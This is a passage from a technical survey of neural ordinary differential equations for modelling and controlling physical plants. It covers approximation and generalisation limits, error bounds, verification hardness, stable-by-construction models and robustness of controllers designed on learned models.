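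Uniqueness also prevents trajectories from crossing. In an autonomous model, whose vector field depends only on the state, two trajectories that pass through the same state must trace the same path, because both solve the same equation from there, forwards and backwards in time. With a single state variable, trajectories therefore keep their order, so no such neural ODE can send −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) reports that a model trained on this task sent every input to zero, which is the best compromise under a squared error. Kidger gives a similar example, in which no flow on the line can move 0 to one side of both −1 and ½.

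An extra dimension removes the obstacle. Add a second variable y that starts at zero, and let

x' = −πy, y' = πx.

After one unit of time, every point (x, 0) has travelled half a circle to (−x, 0). The points that start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) follow each other round the same circle and never meet. But the restriction also exists in higher dimensions. *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (2019) identifies a wider class of maps that a neural ODE cannot represent without added dimensions, including some that are continuous and invertible.

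Non-crossing does not restrict a plant model that contains the complete state, because the plant's own trajectories do not cross either. It becomes a problem when a variable is missing. For example, an autonomous pendulum model with θ as its only variable can never reverse direction. If nobody knows which variable is missing, the engineer can add an unlabeled one and let training determine what it represents, but the controller then also has to estimate that variable's initial value from past measurements.

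The non-crossing property holds for exact solutions of the equation, but a coarse numerical solver can violate it. The exact flow of x' = −2x takes x to about 0.14x after one unit of time. One Euler step of size 1 takes x to x − 2x = −x, a map that no exact flow on the line can produce.

### What a large enough network can represent

Within these limits, neural ODEs can closely approximate a wide range of systems. In *Universal Approximation of Dynamical Systems by Semi-Autonomous Neural ODEs and Applications*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove this for any plant with a Lipschitz vector field. Given any bounded set of starting states, finite horizon T and tolerance, a wide enough network has weights that keep every model trajectory within the tolerance of the plant's trajectory from the same starting state up to time T. Time is an input to the network, so the theorem also covers plants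 whose behaviour changes over time in a known way.

For smoother plants, the theorem also bounds the squared trajectory error, totalled over starting states, by C/P, where P is the number of neurons. This requires the vector field to have more than (d + 1)/2 + 2 derivatives in a suitable sense, where d is the number of state variables. That means four derivatives for the pendulum and nine for a plant with 12 state variables. The constant C depends on the plant, the horizon and the set of starting states, but not on P, and the theorem gives no numerical value for it.

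Like the existence theorem of Pacifico and colleagues, these results do not guarantee that training will find the good weights. Finite data, gradient descent and the numerical solver can each lead it to different ones.

The solver alone can be enough. Suppose a plant obeys x' = −20x, an engineer samples it without noise every 0.2 seconds, and the model is x' = λx with one coefficient to learn. The model family contains the exact answer. But if the solver takes a single Euler step between samples (one straight-line step along the current velocity), the predictions match the data perfectly when

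1 + 0.2λ = e^(−4),

which gives λ = −4.9. Training that reaches zero loss has learned a decay rate four times too slow. With ten Euler steps between samples, the nearest perfect fit is −16.5.

Training on longer predictions does not help. Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, prove that as the training horizon T grows, the average loss shrinks to zero for every coefficient at which the solver is stable, which in this example means every λ between −10 and 0. For the true value of −20, the solver's predictions grow without bound and the loss goes to infinity. They also show that for unstable plants, the minimum becomes so sharp that gradient descent converges to it only if the step size shrinks like 1/T².

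Finite data impose a separate limit. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, prove that algorithms that use only a function's values at sample points, including gradient descent and its variants, cannot in general achieve the accuracy that approximation theorems show is possible for networks. In experiments, Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, found that trained networks did relatively poorly on smooth functions, for which the approximation theorems are strongest. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) makes some progress on closing the gap by describing networks and a loss function for which every minimiser provably achieves a near-optimal rate, but training adjusts only the weights in the final layer.

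### From vector-field error to trajectory error

Suppose training has produced a model whose mismatch is at most ε at every state the plant visits. Let x follow the plant, x' = f(x), let x̂ follow the model, x̂' = f̂(x̂), and start both at the same state. Their distance r = |x − x̂| grows no faster than the difference between their velocities. Adding and subtracting f̂(x) splits this difference into two parts:

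r' ≤ |f(x) − f̂(x)| + |f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)| ≤ ε + Lr.

The mismatch contributes ε, and the model's Lipschitz constant L limits how much the existing distance adds. Solving r' = ε + Lr from r(0) = 0 gives the largest possible error,

r(t) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the bound is 0.032 at t = 1 and about 110 at t = 5. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 at t = 5 would require a vector field accurate to about one part in a million. Because the bound grows without limit over time, approximation theorems of this kind specify a finite horizon.

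The pendulum with its motor off has L = 2. Suppose the model is the pendulum equation, and the plant has an extra acceleration of 0.01 from a slight imbalance. If both rods start at rest and exactly upright, the model's rod stays there. The plant's rod has tilted by a third of a degree after one second and has fallen to about 145 degrees after five. The bound of 110 is far too pessimistic here, but the model's prediction is still useless. The bound is exact for some systems, such as x' = 2x + 0.01 compared with x' = 2x, both starting from zero.

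A Lipschitz constant limits how fast trajectories can separate, but it ignores whether they separate at all. A system contracts at rate c if

(x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ −c|x − y|²

for every pair of states. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) presents this as a one-sided Lipschitz condition, which keeps the sign that the ordinary constant discards. If the model contracts, the same derivation gives r' ≤ ε − cr, and therefore

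r(t) ≤ (ε/c)(1 − e^(−ct)) < ε/c.

With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error stays below 0.01 forever. The equation x' = −x meets this condition. Its ordinary Lipschitz constant is also 1, and a bound based only on that constant would be 1.47 at t = 5.

Feedback can turn a system that amplifies errors into one that contracts. Under the law T = −0.75θ − 0.5ω, the linear pendulum contracts at a rate of at least 0.43 when distance is measured by √V, where V is the Lyapunov function found earlier. It does not contract in ordinary distance, because a tilted rod picks up speed before it settles. The extra acceleration of 0.01 that toppled the uncontrolled rod moves the controlled one by only 0.14 degrees. A model can therefore be accurate enough to design a controller for a system even if it is too inaccurate to predict the uncontrolled system for five seconds.

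### A close fit can change stability

Bounds on trajectories do not settle whether a model has the right equilibria. Take the plant x' = −x and the model

x' = −x + 0.01 sin(300x).

The two vector fields never differ by more than 0.01. The plant's equilibrium at zero is stable, because the slope of its vector field there is −1. The model's slope at zero is −1 + 0.01 × 300 = +2, so its equilibrium is unstable. Model trajectories that start near zero move away and settle at x = 0.0076 or x = −0.0076, two stable equilibria that the plant lacks.

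The rippled equation is still approximately stable. Whenever |x| is greater than 0.01, the term −x outweighs the ripple and pushes the state inwards, so every trajectory ends up within 0.01 of zero. The same argument applies if x' = −x is the model and the rippled equation is the plant. A proof that the model converges to zero then doesn't hold for the plant, but the plant's state still ends up within 0.01 of zero. This is input-to-state stability, with the mismatch between model and plant as the disturbance.

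How much of the plant's stability a learned model preserves depends on how strongly the plant returns to its equilibrium. For x' = −x³, where this pull is very weak near zero, a constant error of 0.01 moves the resting point from 0 to 0.22. For a frictionless pendulum swinging about its hanging position, even an arbitrarily small error can make the model unstable. If the model adds a spurious acceleration of 0.01ω, where ω is the angular velocity, small swings double in size about every 140 seconds, while the real pendulum's swings stay the same size.

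To preserve an equilibrium's stability exactly, the model has to match its position and come close enough to the slope there. For x' = −x, a slope error below 1 is enough. The repair by Abuduweili and Liu, described earlier, therefore matched linear approximations as well as predictions. Ordinary training provides no such match, though it may appear to. Farenga and Manzoni show that if a model's total error near a stable equilibrium stays finite as Euler predictions grow longer, the model's linear approximation there must lie in the solver's stability region, which depends on the step size and not on the plant. They conclude that the stability gained from long predictions is a numerical effect and not evidence of a faithful model.

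Their alternative trains the network without the solver. It joins consecutive samples with straight lines, picks random points on them and fits the network to the slope of the line at each point. In their experiments, this reduced errors in both the predictions and the slopes of the vector field more than tenfold compared with prediction-based training. But it improves the slopes only along the directions in which recorded trajectories moved, so the slope along a rarely excited direction can still have the wrong sign.

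### Between the samples

The Grönwall calculation assumed a bound ε at every state the plant visits. As Huang and colleagues' hypothetical bumps showed, recordings alone cannot provide one, but a smoothness assumption can fill the gaps. If the mismatch is at most δ at the samples and has Lipschitz constant M, then at a distance h from the nearest sample it is at most

δ + Mh.

M is no larger than the plant's Lipschitz constant, which the engineer has to assume, plus the network's, which the weights limit.

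If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and the samples lie on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, each axis has 21 points. Two state variables need 21² = 441 samples. Adding the motor's torque as a third axis raises the number to 9,261. A rigid body such as a drone usually has twelve state variables (position, orientation and their rates), which need about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples. At a thousand samples per second, recording them would take over 200,000 years.

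Even that grid is coarse. In two dimensions, the centre of a cell is 0.07 from the nearest sample, so with M = 3 the bound there is δ + 0.21. Reducing the second term to 0.01 takes about 180,000 samples. In twelve dimensions, the same spacing puts the centre of a cell 0.17 from the nearest sample, so the bound is weaker.

Li and colleagues present their C/P rate as free from this curse of dimensionality, because the number of neurons needed grows only in inverse proportion to the permitted squared error. The rate concerns the size of the network when the plant is fully known, and it does not reduce the number of measurements needed to learn how the plant behaves.

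The count is also a worst case because it covers the whole box, and a plant in operation rarely visits all of it. Samples along the plant's usual paths may be enough to make predictions on those paths. Farenga and Manzoni prove that even perfect knowledge of the velocities along trajectories determines the vector field only at the states those trajectories visit. A new controller may take the plant to other states, where these data do not determine the vector field.

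### Averages over new data

Statistical learning theory bounds a model's average error rather than its worst-case error. A generalisation bound limits how much the average error on new data can exceed the average error on the training data. *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks* (Marion, 2023) derives such a bound for neural ODEs in supervised learning, which Marion describes as the first. Each training example pairs a starting state with the output the model should reach at time 1. The theorem assumes that all n pairs are drawn independently from one distribution, that inputs and outputs are bounded, and that the model's coefficients stay within a known limit R.

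The bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√n, apart from a logarithm, if the coefficients are constant, but only like 1/n^(1/4) if they vary over time. Every term is multiplied by a constant B, which contains two factors of e^(KR), again from Grönwall's inequality, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the model's building blocks. With R = 2 and the other constants set to 1, B is about 740, and it would take about 170 million examples to bring just the term for 95% confidence below 0.1. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee this at realistic sample sizes.

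Later results relax some of Marion's restrictions. Marion's proof requires a vector field that is linear in its coefficients, like a pendulum equation with an unknown gravity term. Verma and Kumar (2025), in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, allow weights inside the nonlinear functions, as in an ordinary multilayer network. Their bound also contains an exponential of the Lipschitz constant multiplied by the time horizon. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) obtains the faster 1/√n rate for continuous-depth residual networks.

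In *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs*, Álvarez-López, Liverani and Zuazua (2026) let the network's complexity grow with the number of samples n, because a network of fixed complexity may be unable to fit the training data. They divide the input space into cells and construct weights whose flow squeezes almost all of each cell into a small ball around that cell's average target. The model then behaves like a histogram, whose accuracy statisticians already understand. For a Lipschitz target in d dimensions, the expected squared error shrinks like n^(−2/(2+d)), so halving it takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 128 times as much in twelve. The weights are constructed rather than trained, and the required width can grow faster than any power of n. In their experiments, trained networks often did better than the histogram.

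All of these bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Control tends to violate this because a controller designed on the model changes which states the plant visits. For example, if the training data come from a rod that a stiff controller kept within five degrees of upright, the bounds do not cover a gentler controller that lets the rod swing to 20 degrees. A less serious problem is that consecutive states in a recording depend on each other, so a thousand samples from one run are not a thousand independent examples.

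*Machine Learning and Control* (Zuazua, 2025) presents a bound that allows for such a change. The distance between the test outputs and the model's predictions is at most the distance between the training and test data, plus the average training error, plus a term for how sensitive the network is to its inputs. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, not neural ODEs. To use it in advance, an engineer would have to know how far the future data will be from the training data.

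The average error can also be small even when the model has large errors in cases that matter for safety. For example, the average is 0.01 if the error is 1 from one starting state in a hundred and there is no error from the others.

### How hard verification can be

After training, the network is a completely known function, so questions about it need no more data. One such question is reachability, or whether any trajectory of the model leads from a given set of starting states to a given set of unsafe states. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show that this question can be extremely hard to answer even for small models. Their result covers neural ODEs with five state variables and a piecewise linear vector field, when a numerical solver computes the trajectories in discrete steps.

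The difficulty depends on the time limit. If the number of steps is comparable to the length of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete. A proposed unsafe trajectory can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. If the time limit is written in ordinary digits, the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the description. The problem is then NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. With no time limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly for every such model.

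The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Bournez and colleagues store a tape of zeros and ones in a single number by writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3 in base 4, so a tape that begins 1, 0, 1 becomes a number that begins 0.313. In decimal, numbers with a leading 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those with a leading 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function, such as a ReLU network, read the first symbol. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the leading digit then moves the tape along by one place.

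One state variable holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head. Another holds the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state, and a third provides working space. Each step of the machine takes a few applications of the network.

Verification problems usually specify the starting states as a box, but most numbers in a box contain the digit 0 or 2 and so do not represent a tape. A continuous function that converted them all into valid tapes would map them all to the same tape. The network therefore uses a fourth variable as a flag, which rises above zero as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit and never falls afterwards. The unsafe set consists of the states in which the machine has accepted and the flag is still zero, so the model can reach it exactly when the machine accepts some input.

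With no time limit, no algorithm can decide for every such model whether it reaches the unsafe set, even from a single starting state. The model reaches that set exactly when the Turing machine it simulates halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide halting for all machines.

Bournez and colleagues transfer the result to neural ODEs by showing that each layer of a closely related network is exactly one solver step for a suitable differential equation. The construction adds a fifth variable, and its vector field changes over time. The solver takes steps of size 1, which are too coarse to follow the true solution. It is an open question whether the exact flow of such a neural ODE can also simulate a Turing machine.

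The result describes the worst case over all networks, so it does not rule out a proof about a particular one. The networks in the construction are also unusual in that each shift of the tape multiplies errors by four, so after 20 shifts an error has grown by a factor of about a trillion. Double-precision arithmetic stores only about 26 base-4 digits, and any disturbance to a physical plant would destroy the computation even sooner.

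*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) makes this objection precise. If reachability is undecidable for a class of systems, the answer for some of them must change under arbitrarily small perturbations, so the undecidability can be seen as an artefact of assuming exact numbers. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes a similar result for safety on a bounded state space. One program searches for an unsafe trajectory, while another divides the space into smaller and smaller cells and tries to prove that the system stays safe even with small errors at every step. One of them succeeds unless the system is safe but arbitrarily small perturbations could make it unsafe, and few engineers would want to certify such a system.

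However, the survey notes that under some other definitions of robustness, major verification problems for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching stay undecidable. A decidable problem can also take a lot of computation to solve. According to *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026), polynomial memory is enough if the system tolerates perturbations that are not too small, but the running time may still be exponential. Bournez and colleagues also prove that for slightly wider networks with smooth activation functions, verification over a short horizon is still NP-complete when the question allows a margin of error.

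Restricting the dynamics helps more. If a model contracts at rate 1 and its starting states lie within a distance of 1 of each other, then after 4.6 units of time every trajectory is within 0.01 of any single simulated one. A short simulation with a margin therefore bounds infinitely many trajectories. Bournez and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that networks which never increase distances fall outside the harder classes, because such networks cannot magnify the digits of a number. An engineer can build such a restriction into the network before training, but the network then cannot model plants that do not behave that way.

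## Neural ODEs that are stable by construction

Proving that a trained network is stable normally means finding a Lyapunov function for it, and the search can fail even when the network is stable. Building a Lyapunov function into the model's formula avoids this search. Every choice of weights then gives a stable model, so training can adjust the weights freely.

### The projection of Kolter and Manek

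The best-known construction comes from Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, who first presented it in 2019. They train two networks together. One is an ordinary network f̂ that proposes a velocity at each state, and the other represents a Lyapunov function V. The model follows f̂ wherever the proposed velocity makes V fall fast enough,

∇V(x) · f̂(x) ≤ −αV(x),

where α > 0 is a rate that the designer chooses. Elsewhere, it subtracts just enough of the velocity's component along ∇V, the direction in which V rises most steeply. One formula covers both cases:

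f(x) = f̂(x) − [max(0, ∇V(x) · f̂(x) + αV(x)) / |∇V(x)|²] ∇V(x).

For example, let V = ½(x₁² + x₂²) and α = 0.4. At the state (1, 2), V is 2.5 and ∇V is (1, 2), so V has to fall at a rate of at least 1. Suppose the network proposes the velocity (3, 1), along which V would rise at a rate of 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. That is 6 too much, and dividing by |∇V|² = 5 gives 1.2. The model's velocity is therefore

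(3, 1) − 1.2 × (1, 2) = (1.8, −1.4),

along which V falls at a rate of exactly 1. A proposed velocity of (−3, 0) would already lower V at a rate of 3, so the model would use it unchanged.

The formula divides by zero wherever ∇V vanishes, so V must have no flat point except at the equilibrium. Manek and Kolter ensure this with an input-convex network g. Each of its layers combines the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, adds a freely weighted copy of the input, and applies a convex, non-decreasing activation function. The result is convex in x whatever the weights are. They then set

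V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε|x|²,

where σ is a smoothed ReLU and ε is a small positive constant. This V is a bowl with its only lowest point at the origin.

Along every trajectory V' ≤ −αV, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). If V lies between ε|x|² and M|x|², then

|x(t)| ≤ √(M/ε) |x(0)| e^(−αt/2).

Every trajectory therefore converges to the origin, although it may move away first. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows the distance to grow tenfold.

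The theorem applies to exact solutions, so a coarse solver can still diverge, as Euler's method does on x' = −20x with a step of 0.2. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious gap near the equilibrium. The factor ∇V/|∇V|² grows without limit there, so the projected vector field need not be Lipschitz, and the usual proof that each state has exactly one trajectory does not apply. Suppose f̂ = (1, 0) near the origin in the example above. The projection leaves this velocity almost unchanged just above the origin but reduces it almost to zero just to the right.

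Manek and Kolter tested the method on simulated damped pendulums with several links. With eight links, the prediction errors of the stable model and a plain network both grew at first. Over about 1,000 time steps, the plain network's error kept growing, while the stable model's error fell towards the end. Part of that improvement follows from the design, because the simulated pendulum and the stable model both come to rest, so the late error has to shrink even if the earlier predicted motion was wrong.

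### Energy-based and contracting models

Port-Hamiltonian models build in an energy balance. They have the form

x' = (J(x) − R(x))∇H(x) + G(x)u,

where H is the stored energy. The matrix J satisfies Jᵀ = −J and moves energy between parts of the system without loss. R is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues and describes friction and other losses, while G describes how inputs add or remove energy. Networks can supply all four. Along any trajectory,

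H' = −∇HᵀR∇H + yᵀu, with y = Gᵀ∇H,

so without an input the model can never gain energy, whatever its weights.

The pendulum has this form. With H = ½ω² + 2 cos θ and a friction coefficient c, its equation of motion is ω' = 2 sin θ − cω + 8T. The energy is lowest when the rod hangs down and has a saddle point when the rod is upright. A general port-Hamiltonian model can therefore represent the unstable upright equilibrium, but for the same reason its structure does not guarantee convergence. It also cannot represent a plant that settles into a sustained oscillation, unless an input or an extra state variable accounts for the energy source.

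*Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2025) adds stability by making H an input-convex network with its minimum at a chosen or learned point. All trajectories then stay bounded, and if R is positive definite everywhere, they all converge to that point. The convex version cannot model a plant with more than one equilibrium, such as the complete pendulum.

A contracting model makes any two trajectories with the same input approach each other. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, derive a condition on the weights for models of the form x' = σ(Wx + b). If the slope of the activation function always lies between two positive limits κ₁ and κ₂, the model contracts when every diagonal weight is negative and

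2κ₁|Wᵢᵢ| > κ₂ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|).

An engineer can build in stability by learning the off-diagonal weights in training and then making the diagonal weights negative enough. For example, if the activation function's slope stays between 0.5 and 1 and two state variables are coupled by weights of 1, each diagonal weight must be below −2.

Contraction is a stronger guarantee than convergence to an equilibrium because it also limits how much an initial error can grow, but it excludes more plants. A contracting model has a single equilibrium under a constant input, and even the pendulum under its balancing law is not contracting in Euclidean distance. Zakwan and colleagues' experiments penalise violations of contraction at sampled states instead of ruling them out, and they test image classifiers rather than plants.

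Contraction limits the effect of unmeasured disturbances in the same way it limits the effect of model mismatch. Pouladi (2026), in *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs*, proves a version of this bound for a learned measure of distance. This version also covers trajectories with different known inputs.

Pouladi's learned distance can depend on the input, so the contraction condition must include a term for how fast the distance changes as the input changes. Training only penalises violations of the condition at sampled points, but the theorem applies only if the condition holds throughout a forward invariant set. There is no experimental evidence yet. Pouladi proposes tests on a forced oscillator and an electric motor but has not run them, and labels every result in the paper a placeholder.

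### Stability within a limited region

Many plants recover from small disturbances but not from large ones. Two connected generators, for example, can permanently lose synchrony after a large disturbance. Kolter and Manek's projection distorts a model of such a plant most at the edge of the plant's region of attraction. Trajectories that start on the edge stay on it, so if a level curve of V follows the edge, V should be constant along them, but the projection forces V to decrease there too.

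Harting and colleagues instead replace the velocity's component along ∇V at every state, so that

V' = −|∇V| s(x) (1 − V²),

where s is a learned function that is positive away from the equilibrium. V falls where it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1, and rises where it is above 1. The model's region of attraction is therefore exactly the set V < 1. Their V need not be convex, so the region can have an irregular shape.

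The method was tested on three simulated systems with two state variables each: a mild and a stiff version of the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, and a two-machine power system. The baseline for estimating the region of attraction was a sum-of-squares program, which computes a polynomial Lyapunov function from the known equations. The learned regions classified 98.8%, 97.9% and 96.5% of starting states correctly, compared with 93.3%, 84.8% and 64.8% for the baseline.

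On the power system, the published scores imply that the baseline found about 11% of the true region and the neural ODE about 94%. But 3.3% of the states the neural ODE accepted did not converge, while all those the baseline accepted did. The learned region is exact for the model but only an estimate for the plant, so an engineer who used it as a safe operating range would need to add a margin.

The local model's mean relative error in predicting trajectories inside the region was 0.018 on the mild Van der Pol system, compared with 0.603 for Kolter and Manek's method and 2.92 for a port-Hamiltonian model. On the stiff version, the local model predicted most trajectories well but a few very badly, so its mean error of 0.524 was close to the 0.571 of Kolter and Manek's method, even though its median was much lower, at 0.078 compared with 0.653.

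On the power system, both globally stable models had lower mean errors (0.075 for Kolter and Manek's method and 0.083 for the port-Hamiltonian model) than the local one (0.162). Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to the vector field would make this system globally stable, so falsely assuming global stability reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Several resting states and hysteresis

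A buckled beam can rest bent to either side. The Duffing oscillator is a simple model of this kind of behaviour, with position q, momentum p and energy

H = ½p² + ¼(q² − 1)².

With friction, the system settles at q = 1 or q = −1, with a saddle between them at q = 0. A convex function cannot have two isolated minima, so Roth and colleagues' model can represent only one of these resting states.

*Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues, 2026) replaces the convex energy with a product of several factors. Each factor is a convex function minus its tangent at one chosen point, so it is zero there and positive elsewhere. In one dimension, the factors (q − 1)² and (q + 1)² multiply to (q² − 1)², which is the Duffing potential up to a constant.

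With enough friction, every chosen point is asymptotically stable. The model must also have at least one other equilibrium, since any path between two valleys crosses a pass. Almost every trajectory ends at a chosen point if there are finitely many other equilibria and each is unstable in at least one direction. The weights do not guarantee these conditions, so Heilig and colleagues check them numerically after training.

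Each model was fitted to 50 simulated trajectories, and the training was repeated ten times. The table gives the mean error in the predicted rates of change on test data.

| Test system | Plain neural ODE | Convex energy | Product energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 0.0039 | 0.0883 | 0.0009 |
| Asymmetric Duffing oscillator | 0.0065 | 0.0640 | 0.0034 |
| Pendulum over four magnets | 0.0152 | 0.0842 | 0.0248 |

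On the Duffing oscillator, the convex model's error was more than 20 times that of the plain neural ODE. The product model was the most accurate on both Duffing systems but not on the four-magnet pendulum. It reached the plain network's final loss in fewer training steps on all three systems, by factors of 8.5, 2.7 and 1.8. The product model's equilibria started near their true positions, which gave it some advantage.

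Nguyen, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Structure- and Stability-Preserving Learning of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, require the stable equilibria to be known in advance. They multiply a positive network by a function that is zero at each known equilibrium and 1 outside small balls around these points. The learned model is stable at these equilibria but can have other energy minima.

Nguyen and colleagues' main test used a simulated double pendulum whose angles count full turns, with nine equilibria built into the model. In one run, both links made a full turn before coming to rest. The new model followed this motion, while a convex model returned to zero turns. The two resting positions are physically the same, so the convex model's failure comes partly from the choice of coordinates. They present the comparison only as plots, without error values.

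If the input changes which resting states exist, the plant can show hysteresis, meaning that its resting state depends on past inputs as well as the present one. In x' = u + x − x³, two stable states coexist while u is between about −0.385 and 0.385. If x is at the lower stable state, raising u above about 0.385 makes it jump to the upper one, and it returns only when u falls below about −0.385.

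*Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* models such plants with

x' = f(x)(x − g(x, u)),

where the product is taken component by component, f is always negative, and the values of g stay inside a chosen box. At the upper edge of the box, x − g cannot be negative, so the velocity cannot point outwards, and the same holds at the other edges. The box is therefore forward invariant. The equilibria are the solutions of x = g(x, u), and nobody has to specify their number beforehand.

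This form does not guarantee convergence. With f = −1 and g = x + F, it reproduces any vector field F for which x + F stays in the box, including one that produces a slow, sustained oscillation. In the experiments, a controller based on g steered noisy simulated plants to random targets. It brought the levels of two connected tanks to within 5% of their targets in 97% and 98% of cases, an insect population in 90%, and a genetic switch in 99%. The tests included no competing methods, so it's hard to say how much the structure contributed.

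### A stable model of an unstable plant

Manek and Kolter illustrate their stability guarantee with random, untrained networks, whose trajectories all converge. The proof uses no data, so it gives no information about the plant, and a model trained on corrupted recordings has the same guarantee as one trained on good recordings.

Suppose the network f̂ has learned the dynamics of the uncontrolled pendulum near upright perfectly. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.1, it outputs the correct state velocity (θ̇, ω̇) = (0.1, 0.2), so the rod is falling outwards and speeding up. With V = ½(θ² + ω²) and α = 1, the projection changes this to (−0.1, 0). The model's angle now shrinks towards upright while its angular velocity is positive, which is impossible for a real rod. Training could find a different V, but every model of this type with its equilibrium at upright converges there, unlike the real pendulum.

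With the model's equilibrium at the hanging position, the error occurs at the upright position instead. A rod balanced exactly upright stays at rest, but the model must move there because V has to decrease. If V is half the squared distance from hanging and α = 0.1, the model's speed at upright is at least 0.16.

Even if the plant is stable without control, a new controller can destabilise it. Near the hanging position, a pendulum with some friction obeys

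φ'' = −2φ − φ' + 8T,

where φ is the angle from hanging, and it settles on its own. Engineers often add integral action, T = −k∫φ dt, to remove a persistent offset. The characteristic polynomial is then s³ + s² + 2s + 8k, which is stable only for k between 0 and 0.25. A model that matches this plant perfectly, and is provably stable with the motor off, becomes unstable at k = 0.3.

Port-Hamiltonian models are a partial exception. A control law u = −Ky with positive K acts like a damper and can only remove energy, so H still never rises. This result does not extend to integral action.

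Other methods include control in the training. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) requires only that some controller can stabilise the model, so it can represent plants that are unstable without control. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) trains a dynamics model, a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and applies the projection to the model with that controller running. The guarantee covers only that controller, and extending it to the plant still requires a bound on the mismatch between model and plant.

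### Longer predictions from a correct assumption

Engineers often know that a plant will settle, as when a tank drains or hot metal cools. Roth and colleagues provide the best evidence that building this knowledge into a model helps. They compared their stable model with a plain neural ODE and with a port-Hamiltonian model that lacks the convexity requirement.

One comparison used measurements from a real pump and two tanks, with one recording of 1,024 samples for training and another for testing. Over 20 training runs, the stable model had lower average errors on both recordings and varied less from run to run. Roth and colleagues then extended the test with the pump switched off. The stable model predicted that the tanks would drain, as its structure required, while some of the other models predicted oscillating water levels.

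The stable model's advantage was larger with sparser data. One test modelled the temperature of meat in a simulated oven, using two training trajectories of 280 samples each. Adding unlabelled state variables tended to improve the stable model and make the other two worse. Another test modelled a simulated metal-printing process with 40 state variables, using two of 25 trajectories for training. The stable model's error peaked below 30 K and fell as the metal cooled, while the errors of the other two grew rapidly. The unconstrained port-Hamiltonian model had the same problems as the plain neural ODE in all these tests, which suggests that the gain came more from the stability requirement than from the energy balance.

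An energy balance can still help on other systems. *Stochastic Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2026) reports long-term predictions about ten times as accurate as a plain network's on three noisy oscillators. The model received the correct matrix J in advance, so part of the improvement may come from that information.

Roth and colleagues suggest that the plain models failed because two trajectories leave most of a 40-dimensional state space empty, and an unconstrained network can do anything there, including diverge. A stability requirement makes the model converge in those regions, which is correct for cooling metal but not for a Duffing oscillator. It may not be possible to tell from the recordings whether the requirement is appropriate. If they contain only small swings around q = 1, a convex model can fit them well and still miss the other resting state at q = −1.

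## Proofs for controllers that act on a learned model

When a controller designed on a learned model runs on the plant, the model mismatch acts like a disturbance. Suppose the controller makes the model's only state variable obey x' = −cx, with the target at zero. The plant then obeys

x' = −cx + d,

where d is the mismatch. If d never exceeds ε in size, the state settles within ε/c of the target, by the same calculation that limited a contracting model's prediction error.

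With several state variables, a Lyapunov function takes the place of |x|. The proof needs an inequality such as

V' ≤ −a|x|² + b|x|ε,

which makes V fall whenever |x| is larger than bε/a. The state therefore ends up in a region around the target whose size is proportional to ε. This is a case of input-to-state stability.

For the linear pendulum under the law T = −0.75θ − 0.5ω, the Lyapunov function found earlier gives a = 1 and b = 0.4. If the unmodelled acceleration is at most ε, these values imply that the angle ends up at most 0.42ε from upright. An exact calculation for this loop gives 0.25ε. With ε = 0.5, the rod can tilt by up to about 7 degrees, and the Lyapunov bound is about 12 degrees.

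Both calculations assume that the bound ε holds wherever the plant goes. Engineers usually have a credible bound only for a limited region, so the proof must also show that the plant stays there. This is possible if the mismatch is small enough. Suppose c = 1 and the mismatch is at most 0.5 as long as |x| ≤ 1. At |x| = 1 the state moves towards the target at a speed of at least 0.5, so it cannot leave the region. With a mismatch of 1.5, it could leave and enter a region where the mismatch has no known bound.

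### Learned corrections with a limited slope

One way to keep ε small is to keep the physical model and learn only what it leaves out. Engineers know a drone's equations of motion well, apart from aerodynamic effects such as the extra lift close to the ground, which can prevent a clean landing. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network on about six minutes of manual flight to predict these forces. Their controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it commands the rotors to produce.

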